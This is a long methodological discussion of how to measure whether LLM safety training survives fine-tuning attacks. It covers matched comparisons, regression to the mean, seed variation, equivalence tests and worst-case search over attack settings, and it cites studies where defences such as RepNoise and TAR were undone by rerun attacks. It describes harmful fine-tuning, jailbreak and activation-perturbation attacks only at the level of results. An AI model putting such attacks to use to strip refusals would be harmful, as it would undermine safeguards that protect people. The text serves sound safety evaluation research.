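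Resistance to this kind of edit is also weak evidence of resistance to fine-tuning. Hadetskyi and colleagues found Qwen3-32B more resistant than Qwen3-8B, but when Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned both on harmful data, the 32B model had a StrongREJECT score of 0.86 and the 8B model 0.81 (higher is more harmful).

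## How are models matched before they are attacked?

To match models on starting strength, a researcher trains more than the comparison needs, picks those with similar measured strength, and attacks only those. Regression and subtraction instead try to correct for unequal starts after the attack. A matched comparison estimates the effect of the training method at a fixed starting strength, not its total effect.

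### The procedure

1. Every method starts from the same base checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights), which rules out differences in pretraining.
2. Every method uses the same safety prompts and the same harmless prompts. The answers may have to differ, because DPO needs pairs of them.
3. The researcher trains each method at several doses and saves checkpoints during each run.
4. The researcher measures refusal, over-refusal and general ability at every checkpoint, then picks one checkpoint per method so that the picks agree on all three measures within a margin stated in advance.
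5. The researcher tests the chosen checkpoints again on prompts that played no part in the choice.
6. Each chosen model undergoes the same attack, with the same data in the same order, the same number of steps and the same learning rate. The researcher repeats the three measurements at the same steps for every model.

Many studies match only the amount of safety training the models receive. *ThinkSafe* (2026) retrained a rival method, SafePath, on ThinkSafe's prompts because the published methods used different numbers of examples. The SafePath model still gave harmful answers 11.5% of the time, compared with 4.5% for the ThinkSafe model. This is a fair comparison of starting safety, but in a durability test on the same two models, one would start out safer than the other.

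Models matched on behaviour usually differ in dose, the number of safety training examples they received. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (2026) compared SFT and DPO first at equal doses and then under a shared cap on over-refusal. At equal doses, the SFT models resisted attacks better but refused 13.6–66.8% of harmless requests, compared with 3.6–10.8% for the DPO models. Choosing each method's best version under the cap could lead to unequal doses. For one Llama model, the chosen versions used 1,000 examples for DPO and 200 for SFT. If dose affects how quickly a model loses its refusals, a comparison of those two versions includes that effect. Repeating the match at several starting strengths, with different pairs of doses, helps show how large the effect is.

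Saved checkpoints are useful because one training run can offer several combinations of refusal and over-refusal. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) found that extra training could lower over-refusal while raising compliance with harmful requests. But a checkpoint saved halfway through a run isn't quite the same as a model trained on half the data, since most runs lower the learning rate towards the end.

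Some studies already select checkpoints on all three measures. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), for example, preferred checkpoints that refused unsafe requests, answered benign ones and lost little or no general ability. A matching study also has to set a numerical margin for each measure, and the right margin differs between measures. In *Safety for Whom?*, two runs of the same recipe with different seeds differed by up to 8.0 points on XSTest over-refusal but by at most 2.3 points on harmful answers. A 2-point margin on over-refusal would therefore sometimes count two runs of the same recipe as unmatched.

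### Regression to the mean

A measured refusal rate is the true rate plus an error, which is typically about 2 percentage points on a test of 200 prompts when the true rate is near 90%. If a researcher picks checkpoints by their measured rates, the picks will tend to be ones whose errors helped them qualify. Their next measurements will therefore tend to move back towards the average for their method, an effect called regression to the mean.

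Suppose method A's checkpoints have true refusal rates that average 94%, and method B's average 86%. Within each method, the true rates vary by about 2 points, the same as the measurement error. The researcher finds one checkpoint from each method that measures exactly 90%. The best estimate of a checkpoint's true rate is

true rate ≈ method average + r × (measured rate − method average)

where r, the reliability, is the share of the variance in measured rates that comes from true differences. Here r is 0.5, so method A's checkpoint probably refuses about 92% of harmful requests and method B's about 88%. The models look equal but start 4 points apart.

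An attack that did nothing would then make method A look more durable, because on new prompts its model would seem to have gained 2 points while method B's lost 2. A real attack that lowered the log-odds of refusal by 2 in both models would leave method A's model with a refusal rate of about 61% and method B's with about 50%.

The hidden gap equals (1 − r) times the difference between the two methods' averages, so it grows as the methods differ more and as the test becomes less reliable. Policy researchers face the same problem when they match groups on outcomes from before a policy began. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* reports that such matching reduces bias in some settings and creates it in others. *A Quasi-Experimental Study of the Effects of Pre-Kindergarten Education on Pediatric Asthma* summarises findings that the bias is larger when the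 groups differ widely beforehand and when outcomes correlate weakly over time.

Testing the models on fresh prompts reveals the gap, because luck on the old prompts doesn't carry over. Rerunning the old prompts may not reveal it, since a model that always picks its most likely next token will give the same answers. The researcher should use the fresh scores as the starting values, and shouldn't keep drawing new pairs until one also agrees on the fresh prompts, because that would reintroduce the selection bias. Fitting a smooth curve of refusal against dose and picking the dose where it crosses the target also helps, because the curve averages out errors in single checkpoints.

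*SafeBranch* (2026), a study of safety training for agents in simulated environments, shows how noisy checkpoint selection can be. It picked each method's best checkpoint by a score on 32 tasks. If a model succeeds on half of such tasks, the standard error is about 9 points, so the top score among many checkpoints is partly due to luck. The selected checkpoints came from step 30 for one method and step 90 for another, and each method was run with only one seed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) points out a similar problem in earlier research on training randomness, which often did not correct comparisons between two models for the noise in their sampled answers.

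### When the starting ranges do not overlap

Sometimes one method, at every dose, starts out less safe than the weakest version of another. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) shows how this happens, using dose curves that compare DPO with three kinds of steering. Steering changes a model's internal activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. The most effective kind, Flow, uses a small network that learns to move activations from unsafe answers towards safe ones.

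These are the attack success rates on Qwen2.5-1.5B for a prompt that discourages refusals, using the higher-quality training data. CAA, another kind of steering, adds a fixed direction to the activations.

| Training pairs | DPO | Flow | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.9% | 31.8% | 34.5% |
| 200 | 33.5% | 27.4% | 34.0% |
| 500 | 28.8% | 27.6% | 34.3% |
| 1,000 | 24.0% | 26.3% | 34.6% |
| 2,000 | 12.8% | 26.9% | 34.3% |
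| 5,406 | 0.3% | 25.6% | 34.9% |

The rates of DPO and Flow models overlap between about 25% and 32%. A DPO model trained on 500 to 1,000 pairs could be matched with a Flow model trained on all 5,406, but no Flow model could be matched with the strongest DPO model. CAA overlaps with DPO only at doses where DPO barely changed the model's original rate of about 35%, so matching them would compare two safeguards that have little effect.

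One way to match the models is to give the weaker method a larger dose, but this may not work, as Kim and colleagues found with SFT. Lowering the stronger method's dose is more reliable, although researchers then learn little about that method at its normal strength. They could also attack the stronger model until it falls to the weaker one's level and compare how much each loses from there, as Loftus did with forgetting curves. This is a weaker match because a partly attacked model may differ in other ways from one that has never been attacked. If none of these works, the data can't show which method lasts longer from an equal start, and researchers can report only the total effect.

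### Plotting every dose

Instead of choosing a pair, a researcher can attack the model from every dose and plot refusal after the attack against refusal before it, with one curve per method. In this invented example, the two methods each have three doses:

| Safety examples | Method A, before → after | Method B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% → 30% | 60% → 25% |
| 3,000 | 88% → 50% | 75% → 40% |
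| 10,000 | 95% → 70% | 88% → 62% |

Method A's models end 5 to 10 points higher at equal doses, but method B's end 10 to 12 points higher at equal starts, finishing at 40% from a start of 75% and at 62% from a start of 88%. Comparing one matched pair would have revealed only one of these gaps. The plot shows both, and also shows that method A's model starting at 95% and method B's model starting at 60% have no match in the other method.

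The plot requires a separate attack on every model, and each attack needs repeating with several seeds. Regression to the mean also affects the plot. Errors in the starting scores flatten both curves and exaggerate the advantage of whichever method tends to start higher, so accurate starting scores matter as much here as they do for a matched pair. Over-refusal may also change along each curve, so two models at the same point on the horizontal axis are a fair match only if they refuse harmless requests equally often.

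### Six branches from one model

Lu and colleagues obtained closely matched models without selecting any. They took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, after 49 billion tokens of pretraining and made six copies, or branches. They then trained each branch on 500 million tokens from a different source: web text, differently filtered web text, writing about norms and AI behaviour, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those answers.

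Lu and colleagues then put all six branches through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, which included the refusal training, and the same DPO on 60,000 general preference pairs. They ran both stages with three seeds per branch. After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch refused 88.2%. The two also scored within about a point of each other on general ability and instruction following.

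For a test b and a branch c, they defined erosion and protection as

E_b(c) = R_b(c after SFT) − R_b(c after the later stage)

P_b(c) = E_b(web) − E_b(c)

Positive protection means that a branch lost less refusal than the web branch. These are the results after DPO, in percentage points, without the test prompts that overlapped with the safety text:

| Test | Erosion, web branch | Erosion, safety branch | Protection |
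|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

XSTest accounts for about two-thirds of the average protection, but the safety branch loses less than the web branch on all three tests. It also loses less when the average refusal rates are converted to log-odds, with a drop of about 1.43 compared with about 1.85 for the web branch.

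Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Lu and colleagues used GRPO to teach both branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the branches reached almost equal accuracy (59.4% for web and 58.7% for safety). Refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. In the one seed that Lu and colleagues checked, DPO moved both branches' weights equally far, so a smaller weight change doesn't explain the safety branch's protection under DPO there. The safety branch's output drift on held-out answers was about 10% lower than the web branch's, but its erosion was about 25% lower.

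The safety branch may have been better protected simply because it had seen more safety text. A test of this explanation used two more branches, trained on the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders. Average erosion was about 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 when it came first. The total amount of safety text therefore can't explain the protection, although text seen last may have a stronger effect than text seen earlier.

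The protection shrank when the safety text was a smaller share of pretraining. It was 9.1 points at the original checkpoint, where the 500 million tokens equaled about 1% of the earlier training. At a later checkpoint, where they equaled 0.1%, it was 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds. After 4 trillion tokens, it was about 0.5 points. A ceiling limits this last figure, because both branches still refused over 99% of AdvBench prompts after DPO. On the other two tests, the safety branch finished slightly below the web branch.

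The branches were not matched on over-refusal. In a separate check, the safety branch kept 13.5 points more of its refusals than the web branch did on harmless prompts from OR-Bench's hard set, compared with an average of 8.3 points more on the four harmful sets. Much of the refusal behavior that survived therefore seems to be a general reluctance to answer, and a harm classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were. The safety branch also scored 0.9 points lower on general ability, a gap that existed before DPO.

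Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Pythia-1B, from a different model family, where the two branches' starting refusal rates were less closely matched. The web branch began at 84.3% and lost 25.3 points, and the safety branch began at 79.6% and lost 10.5. The lower start is unlikely to explain the smaller loss, because an equal loss in log-odds would have lowered the safety branch's refusal rate by about 28 points. Over-refusal was almost identical in the two branches (37.8% and 37.7%), a closer match than in the original experiment.

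In the later training, DPO rewarded generally helpful answers and GRPO rewarded correct arithmetic, so the experiments measure accidental loss of refusal. A fine-tuning attack might remove refusals from both branches equally fast.

### A non-significant difference is not a match

Lu and colleagues checked whether the branches started alike by testing whether any differed from the safety branch after SFT. None differed significantly at the usual 5% level. The web branch's p-value was 0.069, meaning that a difference at least as large as the one observed would appear about 7% of the time if the two branches' true averages were equal.

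That doesn't show that the averages are equal. With three seeds per branch, a test can easily miss a real difference, and fewer seeds would make this more likely. A combined test of all six branches gave an F statistic of 3.3. With 18 models, this corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04, which is some evidence that the branches did not all start at the same rate.

Concluding that an effect is absent because a test was not significant is a common mistake, according to Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*. No test can prove that a difference is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* notes, but a test can show that it is probably too small to matter. The researcher first chooses a margin Δ, the smallest difference that would matter. The standard procedure then runs two one-sided tests. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes the logic as assuming that a large difference exists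 in one direction or the other, and trying to reject both assumptions. If d is the measured difference and SE its standard error, the two statistics are

t₁ = (d + Δ) / SE and t₂ = (d − Δ) / SE

The models count as equivalent if t₁ is above the critical value and t₂ is below minus the critical value. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ.

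The p-value of 0.069 and the difference of 1.3 points imply a 90% interval of roughly 0.2 to 2.4 points, assuming the p-value refers to the same average refusal rates. The web and safety branches are therefore equivalent with a margin of 3 points but not with a margin of 2. This uncertainty has little effect on the main finding, because the web branch started higher but finished about 7 points lower, whereas equal losses in log-odds would have left it higher.

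The margin should depend on how much a difference at the start could change the result at the end. Medical researchers do something similar when they use 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale, the point at which patients with back pain report feeling slightly better. For refusal, the logistic model gives a rough guide. If an attack lowers both models' log-odds equally, it multiplies a small starting gap by

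R(T)(1 − R(T)) / (R(0)(1 − R(0)))

For models that fall from 90% to 50%, this is 0.25 / 0.09, or about 2.8. A starting gap of 2 points would grow to more than 5. To keep the false difference below 2 points, the margin would have to be about 0.7 points.

Few studies could show equivalence that precisely. With 200 independent prompts per model and refusal rates near 90%, the 90% interval for the difference between two models with identical measured rates would be about ±5 points. Narrowing that to ±0.7 would take roughly 10,000 prompts per model, though testing both models on the same prompts usually reduces the number. This calculation covers only two particular checkpoints, so a claim that two methods start alike on average also has to account for variation between training runs, which requires enough seeds to estimate each method's average precisely.

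### Attacking an undefended twin

Studies of defences often use a weaker control, attacking each defended model and an undefended version of it in the same way. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) did this with six defences on four chat models. They fine-tuned every model on the same harmful data at three learning rates, which gave 72 defended runs and 12 undefended ones, and measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 checkpoints in each run.

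In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start, and its StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average. For Llama-3.1-8B, the highest learning rate brought all six defended models to between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended twin to 0.528. Unequal starts matter little to this result, because an attack of this length removed practically all of the defended models' advantage, however safe they were at first. The similar endpoints don't show that the models lost safety at the same speed, since one defence may have lasted much longer than another.

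The control is harder to use when the two models differ before the attack. On Zephyr-7B, a defence called VAA kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout, but the undefended twin was more harmful than most of the defended models before the attack. The VAA model also started with a general ability score of 0.425, against 0.664 for its twin, and finished at 0.378 at the highest learning rate. Its low harmfulness could come from durable refusals, a safer start or damage to the model. The two models share the same pretraining and attack, but differ in starting safety, ability and amount of safety training.

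For four of the six defences, Zloczower and colleagues chose the version that did best on a combination of harmfulness and general ability. They measured ability with the same 600 questions when choosing versions and during the attack, so the chosen versions' starting ability is probably somewhat overstated. They also used one seed per run.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) turns a similar control into a score. It trains one model for safety and then for helpfulness, and compares it with a twin trained only for helpfulness:

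persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

S_both is the safety score after both stages, S_help is the twin's score, and S_safe is the score after safety training alone. A persistence of 0 means the helpfulness training cancelled the whole safety gain, and 1 means it cancelled none. Persistence becomes unstable if the safety training achieved little, because the denominator is then close to zero.

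The choice between persistence and a simple before-and-after difference can reverse a ranking. Guan and colleagues gave DPO and Flow the same 5,406 training pairs, then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 harmless examples. These are the attack success rates, averaged over three models, for a role-play prompt and for the prompt that discourages refusals:

| | Role-play, before → after | Anti-refusal, before → after |
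|---|---|---|
| No added safeguard | 41.1% → 73.5% | 28.8% → 39.4% |
| DPO | 2.7% → 43.6% | 1.7% → 14.9% |
| Flow | 30.8% → 60.2% | 19.8% → 35.8% |

The study matched DPO and Flow on the number of training pairs but not on starting strength, so neither the rise in the rate nor the persistence shows which method would last longer from an equal start. The two measures also favor different methods. On the role-play prompt, the rate rose by 40.9 points with DPO and 29.4 with Flow, which makes Flow look more durable. But with the model with no added safeguard as the twin, persistence is about 0.42 for DPO and 0.31 for Flow. On the anti-refusal prompt, persistence is 0.65 for DPO and 0.18 for Flow. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between models. On the role-play prompt, the rate with DPO rose from 6.7% to 86.9% on Qwen2.5-14B, but only from 0% to 2.9% on Llama-3.1-8B.

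Changing the layer within one method had an even larger effect. Guan and colleagues applied Flow to either layer 8 or layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, using the same training data. Before the harmless fine-tuning, the role-play prompt had an attack success rate of 7.7% with layer 8 and 15.3% with layer 16. Afterward, the rates were 71.2% and 9.9%. A researcher who matched a DPO model with Flow could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the layer, so the matched design has to fix a method's settings before the attack and report results for more than one setting.

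## How much do results vary when the same attack is repeated?

The same attack on the same model can give a different result each time, because training and testing both involve random choices. Matching the models beforehand doesn't remove this variation. If a researcher uses one model per method and attacks each model only once, a difference in the results may come from the order of the attack data rather than from the methods.

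### Sources of variation

| Source | What the researcher repeats | What the repeats measure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-training seed | The safety training, then the attack | How much durability differs between models trained by one method |
| Attack seed and data order | The attack on one safety-trained model | How reliably the attack works on that model |
| Answer sampling | The test of one attacked model | How much the score depends on which answers the model happened to write |
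| Test prompts | The test, with other harmful requests | Whether the score holds beyond the original prompts |
| Judge | The scoring of the same answers, with another judge | Whether the score depends on how the judge defines a harmful answer |

Sampling answers adds noise whenever the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, is above zero. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) put the same 440 unsafe requests to the same model five times at a temperature of 0.7. The scores varied enough that relying on a single run could change a researcher's interpretation. They generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals, so a score measured after an attack is probably noisier than one measured before it.

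A temperature of zero removes this noise but can also change the average harmfulness. The fine-tuned Llama models in the study were always more harmful on average at 0.7 than at zero, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. A durability study therefore has to use the same temperature before and after the attack.

Repeating the scoring with the same judge reveals little about the judge's errors, because the judge will tend to repeat them. Hossain and colleagues used two versions of the StrongREJECT judge. The version that applies the written rubric showed no benefit from the CRL defence after malicious attacks. Under the other version, a smaller model fine-tuned to predict the rubric's scores, CRL lowered average harmfulness from 0.76 to 0.70. A reader who saw only one set of scores could conclude that CRL does nothing or that it helps a little, depending on which set they saw.

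### Rerunning published attacks

In 2024, Qi and colleagues showed that randomness in the attack alone can decide whether a defence appears to work. They reran published attacks on two models that the defences' inventors had released. One was Llama-2-7B-Chat trained with RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal representations of harmful questions and answers towards random noise. The other was Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with TAR to remove hazardous biology knowledge.

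RepNoise's original code kept the attack data in a fixed order and always picked the model's most likely next word, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times, changing nothing else. RepNoise's published scores fell within the range of their results. But at two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five attacked models was almost as harmful as the undefended model after the same attack.

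They also ran three of the original TAR attacks five times each. Before the attacks, the TAR model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio was about 25%, the same as guessing. TAR's inventors had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. These figures were again within the range of the new runs, but the most successful run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%. The undefended model scored 71%.

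TAR's code was supposed to shuffle the attack data, but Qi and colleagues found that one of its library functions could restore a fixed order or replace the researcher's seed with a default. A researcher could then try five seeds, get five matching results, and wrongly conclude that the outcome was stable. Researchers could catch this by checking that the data order differs between runs.

Several differences in set-up also changed the results:

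- **Training code.** The attacks succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the inventors' code with a widely used training program. RepNoise's code had calculated the training loss on filler tokens as well as on the answers.
- **Training settings.** A small change turned an attack on TAR that sometimes failed into one that worked consistently.
- **Question format.** An earlier release of the TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio in the standard format. It scored over 45% when Qi and colleagues used the model's normal chat format and read its full answers.
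- **Test questions.** Three-quarters of the questions in the RepNoise test also appeared in the attack data. With separate sets of questions, the RepNoise model was still no safer than the undefended one after the attack.

Running more seeds would not have revealed any of these problems, because they come from fixed differences between set-ups rather than from chance. Researchers therefore need to vary the seeds and also check that their conclusion holds under other reasonable set-ups.

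### How large the spread is

Fraser and colleagues provide one of the clearest measurements of how much results vary when harmless fine-tuning is repeated. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on each of two general instruction datasets, with five seeds per combination, and tested the models after each of five passes over the data. Their harmfulness score is the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfils.

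Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the effect varied with the seed. The range was widest for Llama-3.2-1B after four passes over one dataset, where five runs scored from 0.73 to 0.82. That 9-point range implies a standard deviation of about 4 points, so two methods that each had one run in this setting could differ by several points through luck alone.

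Results can also vary widely for attacks that leave the weights unchanged. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by disturbing its internal activations, using three seeds. One measure of the attack's success was 42%, 56% and 65% across the seeds, while the other stayed between 92% and 98%. The 23-point range in the first measure is larger than many of the differences that researchers attribute to safety-training methods, though the paper describes this variation as not substantial.

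The spread also depends on the test. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned models on ordinary language tasks with five seeds. The standard deviation in accuracy was about 4.3 percentage points on one task and 0.3 on another (variances of 18.2 and 0.07). The paper suggests that results may be more stable on tasks with larger datasets or simpler decisions. A durability study therefore can't safely reuse an estimate of seed variation from a different attack or test.

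### Why repeating the attack isn't enough

Repeating the same attack five times on one safety-trained model shows how reliably the attack removes that model's refusals, but not whether the safety training method would produce an equally durable model if the researcher ran it again.

Suppose a researcher trains one model with method A and one with method B, then attacks each five times. Method A's model ends with refusal rates of 59% to 65%, averaging 62%, and method B's ends with 47% to 53%, averaging 50%. The ranges don't overlap, so method A appears clearly better.

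But suppose that, for either method, average refusal after the attack varies across training seeds with a standard deviation of 8 points, while results from repeated attacks on one model vary with a standard deviation of only 3 points. Two models trained by the same method would then differ by at least 12 points about 30% of the time, even after averaging five attacks on each. Running 100 attacks on each model would hardly change this, because every attack would start from the same two models.

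Training five models per method and attacking each once would take the same number of attacks as attacking one model per method five times, and it would cut the standard deviation of the gap between the methods' averages from about 11.5 points to 5.4. But it would require eight more safety-training runs, which may explain why researchers often attack a single released model instead.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* shows that retraining can affect results even before any fine-tuning attack. The study used base models from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset. Each base model went through the same later training, including the safety data, with two seeds that changed only the order of the training examples. The study then measured how often 3,212 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) worked on the resulting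 150 models.

The pretraining dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in starting safety strength between models, the pretraining run for 32%, and the seed of the later training for 19%. These shares are uncertain, and the seed's could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 37%. The study didn't fine-tune the finished models to remove their refusals, so the shares don't cover durability. But if the order of the training examples affects how safe a model is at the start, it could also affect how long that safety lasts.

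Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee the same model. The study repeated one pretraining run twice on its own hardware, with the same seed and identical initial weights. The original and the two new models were barely more alike in which jailbreaks worked on them than models trained from different seeds. Small differences in how processors carry out calculations can build up over a long run, so a published seed makes a result easier to check but doesn't remove the need to repeat the training.

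Repeatedly attacking a single model is still useful, for example when a developer needs to know how durable particular weights are before publishing them. For the same reason, Qi and colleagues' results are strong evidence about the released RepNoise and TAR models, but they are weaker evidence about how durable a newly trained RepNoise or TAR model would be.

Later studies have only partly followed Qi and colleagues' advice to repeat experiments. Lu and colleagues ran both the safety training and the later DPO with three seeds, whereas Zloczower and colleagues used a single seed. Hossain and colleagues tried many more attack settings than most earlier studies, but they attacked one trained copy of each defended model.

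### Average and worst case

Researchers can report the results of a repeated attack as an average or a worst case. Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case for defences against deliberate attackers, because the defender can't control which seed an attacker uses. An attacker can run the attack several times and keep the most harmful model.

Suppose a single run of an attack succeeds with probability 0.3. The probability that at least one of five runs succeeds is

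1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ = 0.83

Suppose an attack on one defence succeeds in 30% of runs. A successful run leaves a model that complies with 80% of harmful requests, and a failed run leaves one that complies with 10%. Average compliance is then 31%, the same as for a second defence that leaves a model complying with 31% of requests every time. But an attacker who repeats the attack five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one 80% model from the first defence and no chance of getting one from the second.

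For accidents, the average is more informative. If 1,000 developers each fine-tune the first model once for ordinary purposes, and the probabilities are the same, about 300 will end up with a very unsafe model. Because none of them is trying to find the worst seed, the most harmful run would be a poor measure of the overall risk. The share of runs that fail badly is still worth reporting alongside the average.

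An attack that works 30% of the time needs an average of 3.3 runs to succeed once, so a defence that lowers the success probability from 100% to 30% roughly triples the attacker's expected computing bill. This helps, but only a little if each run costs a few dollars.

Even the worst result from a few runs may be much milder than the true worst case. If an attack has a 0.3 probability of success on each run, a researcher who runs it five times will see no successes 17% of the time.

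An average also depends on which attacks it includes. TAR's inventors averaged their main results over 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same dataset with different training settings. Two attacks largely defeated the defence, but they made up only 7% of the average. Qi and colleagues argue that such an average should account for how similar the attacks are, and that the two failures matter more for security.

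### The worst of 40 trials

Hossain and colleagues searched over attack settings for the worst case. For each pair of model and fine-tuning attack, they ran 40 trials using Optuna, a program that uses the results of earlier trials to choose promising settings for later ones. In each trial, they trained the model, measured its StrongREJECT score and gave it a general exam. They discarded trials in which the exam score dropped by more than their limit of one-tenth, then kept the most harmful of the rest.

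Trying several attack settings and reporting the attack's best score is a better test of security than a single run with default settings, because a real attacker can also try several. But the best score is partly luck, as it is when researchers select checkpoints, and it tends to rise with the number of trials even if all the settings are equally good.

The table shows the expected highest score when every trial has a true average of 0.70 and the scores follow a normal distribution. The two models differ only in how much their scores vary from run to run.

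| Number of trials | Standard deviation 0.02 | Standard deviation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 40 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

After 40 trials, the noisier model looks 0.07 more harmful, although its average is the same. If a researcher ran 40 trials on the noisier model and 10 on an identical copy, the first would look about 0.03 more harmful, so search budgets have to be equal. Real searches differ from this example because some settings truly are better than others and Optuna concentrates its later trials on the promising ones.

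Hossain and colleagues used the same budget for most comparisons, with two exceptions. They ran 30 trials instead of 40 on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which probably made little difference. In the example above, it would change the highest score by less than 0.01. They also didn't search for the best settings for the attack on a model's internal representation of the prompt, because each run took seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning attack. This attack looked comparatively mild on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, perhaps partly because the other attacks had 40 chances to score highly. However, its settings came from earlier work that had reported high success rates.

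Their average over malicious attacks is also affected, because it uses the highest score from each attack's search. It therefore measures average worst-case harmfulness rather than the harmfulness to expect from a typical run.

A high harm score can come from luck in training or luck in measurement. If a favourable data order makes a model more harmful, the attacker can keep that model, so the score reflects a real danger. If the model happened to write worse answers during the test, or the judge scored them too harshly, the attacker gains nothing. Recording only the highest score from a search doesn't show how much each kind of luck contributed.

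Chance also affects which trials pass the exam limit. Hossain and colleagues used 560 exam questions, so the score of a model that answers about 45% correctly has a standard error of roughly 2 percentage points. They allowed such a model to drop by at most 4.5 points. A trial that damaged the model slightly more than this could still pass with a lucky exam score, and a search for the most harmful model may favour such trials if more damaged models also tend to be more harmful.

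Two further tests would separate these effects. Retesting the winning model on new prompts, with newly sampled answers, would remove most of the luck in measurement. Retraining with the winning settings and several new seeds would show how often those settings work. Hossain and colleagues describe neither test. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on them, because every model's worst score was above 0.74, but the small differences between models might. For example, CRL's worst score of 0.87 is only 0.01 below that of the undefended model.

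*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* used a similar correction to find the prompts that worked best on each model. It chose the most effective tenth of the prompts using half of each model's answers, then scored those prompts on the other half.

It also found that the most effective jailbreak on one model often wasn't the most effective on another with the same training. Out of 91 prompt templates, the most effective one was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in the seed of their later training, and in 27% of pairs that came from different pretraining runs on the same data. If fine-tuning attacks behave similarly, the most damaging attack settings for one model won't always be the most damaging for a retrained copy, so researchers would need to search for them on each copy to compare worst cases.

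Choosing the best version of a defence creates the opposite bias, because the lowest of many noisy harmfulness scores makes the defence look better than it is. In a separate experiment, Hossain and colleagues tried 30 settings for each of two defences and kept the version that was least harmful after a weakened attack. Under that attack, the chosen version of Booster, one of the two defences, lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. The researchers then searched for new attack settings against the chosen model, which removes much of the luck from the original attack.

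However, the second search attacked the same trained copy. If that copy was unusually durable because of its safety-training seed, it would stay that way in every later attack. To test whether Booster reliably produces models this durable, researchers would need to repeat the safety training with the chosen settings and several new seeds.

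## How large a difference in durability can the data establish?

Suppose the refusal rate after an attack has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across models trained by the same method. An experiment with five models per method can then reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more between methods. Detecting smaller differences takes more models, and testing each model on more prompts hardly helps.

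### Why more prompts can't replace more seeds

Suppose a researcher safety-trains S models by one method with different seeds, attacks each of them once, and tests them all on the same N harmful prompts. The variance of their average refusal rate is

Var = σ²_prompt / N + σ²_seed / S + σ²_rest / (N × S)

The prompt variance measures how much refusal rates differ between prompts. The seed variance measures how much overall refusal rates differ between models because of chance in the safety training or the attack. The residual variance covers everything else, such as prompts that only one model refuses and chance in sampling the answers.

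Extra prompts can't reduce the seed term because it doesn't contain N. The table assumes an average refusal rate of 50%, a seed standard deviation of 10 percentage points (a variance of 0.01), and a variance of 0.12 for each of the other two terms.

| Prompts | Seeds | Answers to score | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 10.6 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 10.1 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 7.5 |
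| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 5.2 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 10,000 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 3.4 |

With one model, using ten times as many prompts lowers the standard error by only half a point, while spreading the original 200 answers over five models lowers it by three points. Adding seeds also has a limit. With 200 prompts, the standard error stays at or above 2.4 points however many models the researcher trains. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* describes the same limit in psychology, where recruiting more participants usually can't make up for a small set of stimuli.

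Variation between training seeds can be very large. *Projected Distillation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics with three seeds, and the resulting models scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on one test. Retesting a single model typically changed its score by about 0.6 points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between training runs was only about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test.

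If a study trains five models with each of two methods, and the standard deviation across seeds is 10 points, the standard error of the difference between the methods' averages is 10 × √(1/5 + 1/5), or 6.3 points. Ten models give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.31, from the t distribution, instead of the usual 1.96. Seed variation alone gives an interval of about ±15 points.

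Advice on error bars for language model tests often leaves out the seed term because the models being tested are already finished. Miller (2024) calculates in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that about 970 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference between two such models under plausible assumptions.

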